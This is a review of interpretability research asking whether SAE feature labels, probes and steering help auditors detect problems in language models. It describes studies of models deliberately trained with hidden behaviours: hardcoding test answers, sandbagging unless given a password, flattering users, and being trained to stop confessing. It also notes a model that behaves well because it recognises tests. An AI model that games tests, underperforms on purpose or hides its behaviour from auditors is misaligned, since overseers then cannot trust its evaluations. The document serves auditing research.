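A label can describe almost perfectly when a feature fires even though changing the feature has no effect. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages whose grammar they had written. One language is arithmetic with the operator first, as in "+ 3 4". Each operator must be followed by one, two or three expressions, so the model has to track how many are still missing before it can end a sequence.

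Menon and colleagues found an SAE feature that fired when exactly one expression was missing. If the model used it as a counter, holding it at its maximum should make the model write one more expression and stop, or at least change how many it wrote. They held the feature at its maximum, at zero and at the negative of its maximum. In their four examples, the sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote the correct number every time. Similarly, changing a feature that fired only on adjectives made essentially no difference to the share of adjectives in the model's sentences.

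The model must have tracked the count somehow, because more than 99% of its sequences were valid. The count may be spread over several features, so changing one isn't enough, or later layers may read it from a different direction. In either case, the label correctly describes when the feature fires but is misleading about what it does. The study used tiny models and few examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens in larger models.

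### Useless for monitoring, yet steerable

Bal's *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* examines a different failure, in which the feature doesn't fire at all. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 synthetic concepts into eight numbers. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained SAEs on the eight numbers. For each concept, Bal found the feature whose direction was closest to it and ablated that feature while only that concept was present.

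Ablating the matched feature had no effect for 2 of the 22 concepts in a well-trained SAE and for 17 in a deliberately degraded one (the 9% and 77% mentioned earlier). In these cases, the feature had never fired in 500 samples of its concept, so there was nothing to remove.

The paper's summary wrongly applies the 77% figure to features that passed a standard test for a close match. Only one of the 17 had reached the required cosine similarity of 0.90. Most of the others were poor matches, so there was little reason to expect them to fire reliably. When Bal retrained both SAEs under stricter conditions, 3 of 18 close matches were inert in the degraded SAE and, as before, 2 of 22 were inert in the good one.

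The two cases in the good SAE are more interesting because their directions matched almost perfectly, with similarities above 0.999. In both, the toy network had stored two concepts at opposite ends of one axis. Call them A and B, and suppose that A sets the activation to 1 and B sets it to −1. The SAE has a feature with direction 1 whose activation is ReLU(x):

- When A is present, the feature fires with strength 1.
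- When B is present, ReLU(−1) is 0, so the feature is silent and ablating it changes nothing.
- Subtracting the feature's direction from an activation of 0 gives −1, which is B.

The feature is therefore useless for detecting B but effective for producing it. Steering the two features in the negative direction raised the intended concept by about 200 and 310 times the average change in the other concepts.

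Bal tested only the closest match for each concept and ignored whether it pointed in the same direction as the concept or the opposite one. Because feature activations can't be negative, an SAE can reconstruct B only with the help of some other feature, and that feature may well fire when B is present. So the SAE as a whole may not have missed B, but the result still shows that a feature that steers successfully may not work as a monitor. An auditor who wants to use a feature for both steering and monitoring has to test it for each.

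A check on GPT-2 gave little information about how common inert features are in real models. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts, but only seven had an SAE feature that passed a lowered threshold of 0.5. One of the seven was inert, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%. Ablating the seven features changed words related to their own concept by a median of only 1.6 times as much as words for other concepts. The uncertainty range for this ratio included 1, so the features may not have been specific to their concepts.

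### Do SAEs with better labels steer better?

If a good label explained what a feature does, SAEs with better label scores should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three language models. They measured each SAE's average auto-interpretability score and how well its features steered. To score steering, they had a language model judge whether the steered text contained the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent.

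SAEs with better label scores tended to steer better, but the relationship was weak, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30. In a random pair of SAEs, the one with better label scores also steered better about 65% of the time. Some of this relationship may come from differences in the number of active features. Among SAEs with similar numbers of active features, the average correlation was 0.17 and could not be distinguished from zero.

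The link is weak partly because many features hardly affect the output in a recognisable way. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly promote certain words. To find output features, they amplify a feature after a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and measure how much more likely the words that its decoder direction should promote become.

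Input features were common in the early layers of Gemma 2 models and output features in the late layers. Few features scored highly as both. One output feature promoted words for hair, although it did not fire mainly on those words. Steering it at a suitable strength made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, selecting output features improved steering at two layers of Gemma 2 9B, while selecting the same number of features at random did not.

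| SAE features used for steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, as reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| No selection, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with a large effect on the expected words | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report that their method makes steering two to three times better. This is true relative to the AxBench figures, but compared with their own run without selection, the improvement is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Prompting did better than their method. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features with the strongest statistical association with a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

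Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised average steering scores by 13% to 41%, depending on the model, compared with the selection method of Arad and colleagues. The headline figure Wang and colleagues report, 52.52%, is larger because it is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected features.

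After this selection, the correlation between label scores and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper also reports negative correlations, but all of them could be due to chance. Keeping only the best group of features from each SAE probably also made the steering scores noisier, which would weaken any correlation. The study compares whole SAEs, so features with better labels could still steer better within a single SAE. But the study gives an auditor no reason to expect that a high label score makes an intervention more likely to work.

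These benchmarks are also an easier test than an audit. They give high scores when a model mentions a concept, such as cake. A feature that makes a model write about deception would score well even if it never made the model deceive anyone.

### Effects the label doesn't mention

Anthropic noticed the gap between a feature's label and its effects soon after it began steering with SAE features. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, tested 29 features related to social bias and political views. The researchers steered each feature at different strengths and gave the model multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge.

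In tests of 29 features, steering within a certain range changed the model's answers without much harm to its general knowledge. Beyond that range, the model's accuracy dropped sharply. Surprisingly, the range was about the same for every feature.

Some features did what their labels suggested. Steering a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from one end of the steering range to the other increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender-bias score by 10%, although the label might suggest a decrease. It raised the age-bias score even more, by 13%.

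Each estimate relied on only ten sampled answers per question, and with 29 features and many types of bias, some surprising results would appear by chance. Anthropic still concluded that the text on which a feature fires does not necessarily show what the feature does, and later work supports this. In a more recent example, Anthropic found that subtracting the "unsafe and risky code" feature in Mythos Preview reduced unsafe behaviour, and so did strongly amplifying it.

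Testing a label includes measuring behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Changing the "pro-life" feature also affected the model's answers about immigration. If the researchers had measured only answers about abortion, the label would have seemed complete. The effect on immigration suggests that the feature also represents something broader, perhaps conservative opinion in general, or that the two topics are linked elsewhere in the model.

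### When the prediction comes true

A successful intervention can support more than one label. In Tiwari and colleagues' "True" and "False" experiment, the model was instructed to deceive, and removing 16 features flipped 13% of its answers, while the controls had a much smaller effect. This result is consistent with labelling the features "deception", but it doesn't rule out other labels.

If that label is right, removing the features should make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model answered 40% of the statements correctly before the ablation and did no better afterwards. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is correct. Tiwari and colleagues present the result as evidence that the ablation controls the output, not that it restores honesty.

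The features could still be labelled either "evidence that the statement is true" or "tendency to say the word True", since removing either would lead to more "False" answers. An experiment could distinguish the two by having the model answer A or B and swapping which letter means "true" between prompts. If the features represent the truth of the statement, removing them should lead to more answers with whichever letter means "false". If they only promote the word "True", the effect should mostly disappear.

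The size of the effect also limits what the label explains. Removing 54 features left 73% of the answers unchanged. The number of flipped answers peaked at about 96 removed features and then declined, because the additional features pushed the answers in the opposite direction. An auditor who had removed only 16 features, or many more than 96, would have reached a different estimate of how much the answers depend on these features.

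## Do features beat simpler methods at practical tasks?

Ablation and steering test a few features at a time, and the outcome depends on which features, strengths and prompts a researcher chooses. Practical tasks offer a broader test. If an SAE splits a model's activations into the concepts the model uses, its features should make some tasks easier, such as spotting dangerous requests or controlling what the model writes. Researchers can also score performance on these tasks without interpreting any labels.

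The score needs a baseline, because a feature that catches 95% of dangerous requests is only an achievement if simpler methods catch fewer. For detection, the usual baseline is a linear probe. It multiplies the activation vector x by learned weights w and adds a constant:

p = w · x + b

Training sets w and b using examples that people have already sorted into two classes. A sparse probe works the same way but uses the activations of a small set S of SAE features:

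p = Σⱼ uⱼ zⱼ + b, for j in S

While a feature is active, zⱼ is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, so the sparse probe can combine only a few fixed directions, whereas the ordinary probe can use any direction. This puts the sparse probe at a disadvantage, but the restriction might help when data are scarce. With 50 examples and thousands of numbers in each activation, an ordinary probe can usually fit the examples perfectly even if someone assigned the classes at random. A probe limited to a few meaningful concepts is less able to fit chance patterns.

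### 113 datasets, five baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE features with simpler methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They took Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text, picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a sparse probe on them. The baselines were logistic regression (a linear probe), logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

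Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on each dataset's validation data, then applies it to the test data. They ran this procedure with the five baselines alone and again with SAE probes added. Picking by test score would favour whichever side had more methods, since some do well by luck.

Under normal conditions, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried four harder conditions:

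- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced classes, with one class making up as little as 5% of the examples.
- Noisy answers, with up to half of the training answers corrupted.
- Shifted data, where the test examples differ from the training examples, for instance because they are in another language.

Adding SAE probes to the available methods did not meaningfully improve average performance in the first two conditions. In the other two, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

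A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but it failed on shifted data. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.) When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all.

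An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It had used every token in a text, taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in it. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this too:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activation over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, by validation | Better of last token and a probe that weights tokens | 8.7% |

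Anthropic had also given its baseline all the tokens, but by taking the maximum of each number in the activation vector separately. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Taking the maximum of each number gives (3, 3), a direction that neither token had. The stronger baseline learns which tokens deserve attention:

p = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v is a learned direction, and the weights aₜ add up to 1 and are largest for tokens that match a second learned direction. This baseline removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins. The percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets (the paper mentions 60), so the comparison depends on a few datasets. But *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

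### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test closer to auditing. They trained probes to detect harmful user requests, even those disguised with a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training). The training data included both harmful and ordinary requests. The final test used other datasets, jailbreaks absent from the training data, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

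The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, where the researchers had expected the sparse probes to do better. No single SAE feature could fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features fit it well and also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

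This setup left the SAEs little room to do better, because no method can score much above 0.999. But the SAEs did help the team find flaws in the training data. Among the features that best separated the two classes, the team noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless training requests included questions. They removed this and other giveaways before training the final probes. Otherwise the linear probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on the unfamiliar data.

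The team then decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues say this experiment alone would not have justified the decision. They also cite other groups' failures at steering models and removing dangerous knowledge from them, and known problems such as absorption and low sensitivity. They still consider SAEs useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but suspect the field has invested too much in them.

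### Steering and detection on AxBench

AxBench, Wu and colleagues' 2025 steering benchmark, also tests detection. It compares SAE features with a very simple alternative, difference in means, which finds the direction for a concept by taking the average activation on texts that contain it and subtracting the average on texts that don't. Anthropic's contrastive vectors work similarly.

This simple direction beat SAE features at both tasks, and prompting was the best way to steer the model. Arad and colleagues raised the SAE scores to about 0.5 out of 2, but prompting still scored higher.

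AxBench took its concepts from the machine-written labels of SAE features, so it partly tests the labels. If a label is wrong, the feature will fail at the labeled concept even if it is good at detecting or producing something else.

Prompting can't always replace steering in an audit. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model recognises tests can't simply tell it not to. But there is little reason to steer with a feature to get a model to write about a given topic.

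### Safety classifiers that work in several languages

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 models to train classifiers that detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language. For each text, they added up each feature's activations over all tokens and recorded only whether the sum exceeded 1. The classifiers' inputs therefore indicated which features were present but not how strong they were.

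The classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8. A high F1 score means that a detector catches most real cases and raises few false alarms. The classifiers often did better than a probe on the model's last token and a classifier based on word counts. For toxicity, the researchers used texts in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. Classifiers did best when tested in the language they were trained on, with F1 above 0.99 in English. Scores fell only moderately when classifiers trained on English were tested on other languages.

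The SAE classifier used the whole text while the probe used only the last token, so part of the classifier's advantage may come from the extra tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues identified this weakness. In their own tests, reducing features to present or absent did not help significantly.

The transfer between languages is harder to dismiss. It is consistent with the failure of the "living room" feature, since a classifier that uses a whole dictionary can rely on features that work across languages and ignore the rest. But those dictionaries contain at least 16,000 features, so an auditor can't explain the classifier's decision by quoting one or two labels.

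### What does losing to a baseline show about a label?

None of these tasks directly tests whether a label is true. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one feature detected references to Italy with an AUC of 0.989, even though it was wrongly labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A feature with a correct label can also perform worse than a simpler method. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to Smith and colleagues' interpretation of their results, arguing that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's activations into understandable concepts might not give probes that generalise better. Their experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few concepts, which he considered a different question from whether SAEs find the right concepts.

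A commenter in the same discussion added that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmark's. If the two disagreed on 40 of 1,000 requests, a feature that tracked the model's concept perfectly would score only 96% on the benchmark, while a linear probe trained on the benchmark's answers could score 100%. But an auditor who wants to predict what the model will do needs the model's concept. The commenter suggested testing how well features predict the model's future behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read.

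One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggests that the SAE had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues also found more direct support for this when they trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. Marks's objection to sparse probes doesn't apply to this probe, because it could use any direction. Its AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, so some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent in new settings was in the error term.

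The benchmark's labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences, but its output often differed from the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. For 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature beat both logistic regression and a probe with 128 features.

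The feature's advantage on those sentences may only mean that it learned less from the official answers. A classifier that had learned those answers perfectly would get every one of those sentences wrong. Over all the sentences, the feature and the two probes were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse than the probes on the other 75%.

For an auditor, a feature performing worse than a probe is mainly evidence that the feature has low sensitivity. The "living room" label correctly describes the English text that activates the feature, but the feature misses other text that fits the label. If the auditor has good examples of the behaviour, a probe is the better detector. The harmful-intent feature's failure to activate is weak reassurance when a probe on the same activations would have detected more cases. However, the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues showed that a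 probe's success doesn't mean the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Are features better for discovering the unknown?

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only look for something the auditor has already thought of. Peng and colleagues therefore argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. As a small example, nobody at DeepMind had planned to check for questions, but the question-mark feature appeared in a list of features that differed between the two classes.

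Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this into a general method for comparing collections of text:

1. Run every text through a "reader" model, here Llama 3.3 70B, and record which SAE features fire.
2. For each feature, subtract the share of texts where it fires in one collection from the share in the other.
3. Take the 200 features with the largest differences and write new labels for them.
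4. Have a language model summarise the labels as at most ten hypotheses, and have a judge model check each one against the texts.

The model that reads the texts doesn't have to be the one that wrote them, so the method analyses outputs and gives no evidence about the internals of the model under study. Jiang and colleagues used it to find that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models, by 20 percentage points. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 coding problems and told it that it was being evaluated. The share of its answers that showed signs of structured thinking was 19 percentage points higher than in runs without this message.

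They compared their method with two in which a language model reads pairs of answers, proposes differences and then either summarises or clusters them. The SAE method found larger differences on average and used fewer tokens:

| Comparison | SAE method | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several leading models | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
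| A fine-tuned model and its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| With and without a message about testing or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

Much of the saving in the first row comes from processing each text once with the SAE method and reusing the result, while the language-model methods start again for every comparison.

The SAE method was also more reliable than a language model at finding correlations. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method could recover the combinations. A language model given the same texts sometimes missed the combinations, and reshuffling the texts changed what it found.

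These results are encouraging, but Jiang and colleagues designed the language-model baselines themselves and mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they chose for its low cost. The experience of Kantamneni and colleagues suggests waiting to draw conclusions until someone has tried hard to improve those baselines. They had used SAE features to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human texts tended to end with a space. They later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, so it could have revealed the same pattern.

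Marks had changed his mind in a similar way. He mentioned an auditing exercise in which a plain search for texts with related meanings was a good alternative to SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers added that it is unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need only a model's outputs and don't require training an SAE.

The method by Jiang and colleagues also doesn't rely on the original labels being accurate. They wrote new labels because some of the originals were bad, and the judge then tested the hypotheses on the actual texts. A misleading label may waste some time, but it shouldn't lead to a false finding. Missing labels are a more serious problem, because an auditor might be looking for exactly the features that lack them. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had a label, and Jiang and colleagues think this may be because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed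 many harmful features.

Marks sees a further use for features that he thinks matters more than discovery. Suppose all the nurses in a dataset of biographies are women and all the professors are men. A classifier trained to tell the two jobs apart may rely on gender, and the data contain no male nurses or female professors to reveal the mistake. Someone who can read feature labels could remove the gender features without such examples. Marks and colleagues had done this successfully with SAE features, but researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought but stood by the general argument. The approach depends heavily on accurate labels, because the user has no data to check whether the removed features represent gender.

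### Does anyone need an SAE to read a model?

Researchers train SAEs because they consider individual neurons unreadable. Nick Cammarata, who helped run OpenAI's 2023 project to label GPT-2's neurons and now works at Goodfire, rejected that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In a preliminary study of the open model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", since the two can have different meanings. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

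Cammarata argues that the seemingly arbitrary mixture of things a neuron responds to usually has a common theme. A well-known neuron in an old image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers long cited it as evidence of superposition. He thinks it detects V shapes. Other neurons seem to have grown in steps. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had already made a case for studying neurons directly.

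However, a clever enough reader can find a theme in almost any list. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, which was sympathetic to the essay, described a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggested that it might detect things made in Italy. That label is plausible, but it would need to predict new cases. The V-shape label has passed some tests of this kind. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the V-shape neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

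The 90% figure is also a smaller increase than many readers thought when they compared it with the 1.7% of neurons that the OpenAI project had counted as interpretable. As thezvi pointed out, the two numbers come from different models and different standards. When Cammarata returned to GPT-2, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. He warns that any such figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and he did not consider it a significant change to the overall picture.

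Goodfire published more detailed evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the alternatives were random text, which made the test easier.

In a second, more demanding experiment, the researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair. The result ties the description to the neuron's effect on the model, which a detection score can't do. But some neurons have several unrelated meanings, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge. Their appendix includes a "Colorado"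 neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

Neurons have one clear advantage for an auditor, because they are parts of the model itself and leave no error term, but many are needed to preserve the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues found that predictions became only 2.9% worse when they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations and set the rest to zero. They left out a part of each layer that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs falls from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers, far more than the few hundred SAE features that were typically active on a token in Claude 3 Sonnet.

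A full set of accurate descriptions might still not explain what the neurons do together. In Nanda's example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a dangerous plan only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Also, inneratom-ai tested only how many neurons matter, not whether the descriptions are right, and plans to check Cammarata's 90% figure in a separate labelling study.

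## Do features help auditors find planted behaviours?

The purpose of an audit is to reach a correct finding about a model. Good labels, successful steering and accurate probes may all help, but an auditor could have all three and still miss what is wrong with the model. Findings about a released model are also hard to check. When Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, it had no known correct answer to compare this with.

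To test an audit against a known answer, researchers can train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors identify it. If auditors with access to SAE features succeed more often than those without, the features are useful for auditing, regardless of how their labels score on other tests.

### AuditBench

Earlier tests of this kind used a handful of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56, all based on Llama 3.3 70B and trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

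For each planted behaviour, some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. In the milder method, they trained a model on conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. In the stronger method, they also trained it against producing the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the first release, the stronger method cut confessions from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents and from 9% to 1% for models trained on conversations. The researchers combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of hiding it, which made four models per behaviour and 56 in total.

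The auditor is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. By default it can only chat with the model, and in each experiment it gets at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. This standard is generous, because an auditor of a real model would also have to deal with the wrong guesses. Each tool gets 896 runs, 16 on each model.

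The SAE tool gives the agent a list of feature labels, which the researchers prepared in four steps:

1. Run the model on 50 fixed prompts of the kind an investigator might use, and pass its activations at layer 50 through Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B.
2. Keep the 50 most active features at each token.
3. Have Claude Haiku 4.5 discard features that concern only grammar or other low-level patterns.
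4. Have it score how well the remaining features at each token fit a common theme, and discard tokens that score below 0.4.

The last step removes a lot of noise, but it could remove a single revealing feature that fires among unrelated ones. The agent also can't run the SAE on its own conversations, so if it suspects that the model treats Anthropic staff differently, it can't check which features fire when a user claims to work there.

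| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with many generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with many generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated inputs | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing each input | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling makes its answer begin with chosen words. These tools helped only when another model generated 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time.

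Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. Some white-box tools did better. On models that were trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The strongest tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and steering vectors made from prompts that elicit confessions.

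### When did the labels help?

The best case for SAEs was a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The SAE list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent followed these up by asking the model about AI policy and noticed that it opposed regulation of AI in particular.

Two versions of the paper give different counts for this case. In one, the agent never found the behaviour by chat alone and found it in 3 of 16 runs with the SAE list. In the other, it found the behaviour in 1 run by chat alone and in 8 with the SAE list. In both, it found the behaviour in at least 14 runs with the best of the other tools.

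The difference between 3 and 0 could easily be due to chance. The difference between 8 and 1 is less likely to be (p ≈ 0.02), but it is still weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers picked this case as an example of a tool that helped, and the model was one of 12 they had used to develop their tools and choose the 0.4 threshold.

In the second case, the labels were just as relevant but didn't help. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that contains the expected test answers and presenting it as a complete solution. One active feature was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". After seeing this label, the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, but didn't test whether the model would hardcode the answers.

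A likely reason for the difference is that a label usually names a topic, while the auditor needs to know what the model does and when. For the model that opposes regulation, knowing the topic is nearly enough, because an auditor who asks its opinion on AI laws will probably see the behaviour. The cheating model behaves normally on programming problems it can solve, so an auditor who knows only that the topic is programming still has to think of giving it an impossible problem.

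### Having the evidence and using it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. In one of these tests, a judge that knew the hidden behaviour decided whether the tool's output pointed to it. Tools that did well here often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Some of this gap is unavoidable, because recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than guessing the answer. Suppose a tool's output contains good evidence for 60% of models, the agent notices that evidence half the time, and it turns what it notices into the right hypothesis 40% of the time. The tool leads to the right answer in 12% of runs (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4), but a judge with the answer key would score it at 60%. Published examples of revealing features have the same problem, because whoever picked them usually knew what to look for.

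A tool can also distract the agent from a method that would have worked. This was clearest with Petri, an automated tool that runs many prepared scenarios on a model. With Petri's results, the agent identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified strong views on animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone, because it relied on Petri's results instead of exploring for itself. An SAE list carries the same risk because it contains many labels, and the agent has to judge which matter without knowing what it is looking for.

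Claude Haiku 4.5 was also far from the strongest model available in late 2026. A better agent might use the same list more effectively, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Can stronger agents pick the right feature?

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on a narrower skill. Each agent was given a concept, such as "Portuguese" or "clinical symptoms", and had to find the best matching feature among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agent could write its own test texts and see which features fired on them and how strongly. Each agent made three attempts at each of 20 concepts.

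The researchers then scored the chosen feature on new texts and compared it with a reference feature that experts had selected. One score measured how well the feature separated texts about the concept from other texts, including confusing ones such as English text about Portugal. The score ranged from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect separation). The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.91, close to the experts' score of 98.92.

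The agents did much worse on steering. A judge rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the model's output expressed the concept. The score was the gain over the higher-rated of two baselines, no steering and steering in a random direction. The best agent, Grok 4.6, gained about 1.3 points, compared with 2.3 for the expert features. Some of the expert features came from public collections of good steering features, so this comparison may be a little unfair to the agents. But the result agrees with earlier evidence that a feature that detects a concept well may be poor at making the model express it.

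The agents' mistakes are more worrying for audits than their averages, because in two cases an agent ran the right test and misread the result. Claude Opus 5 tested its candidate feature for Portuguese on matching sentences in three languages. The feature fired at 3.81 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on the English one, and the agent submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2's feature for clinical symptoms fired at 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and the agent dismissed this as negligible in its report.

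The agents didn't always misread features. When Opus 5 looked for a "cat" feature, it found one that fired on sentences about cats but also on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". It concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and chose a better one. Human auditors who receive an agent's report would therefore benefit from asking for the raw activations along with its conclusions.

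The task is also easier than an audit because Tan and colleagues told the agents which concept to look for, whereas an auditor first has to work out that the concept matters.

### The sandbagging game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a test with human auditors. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models. Two sandbagged, performing worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

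The auditors, called the blue team, had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each model.

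The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but the benign models' odd behaviours also triggered them. The most useful method was training a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored every sandbagger's full performance, although it sometimes improved the benign models' performance too.

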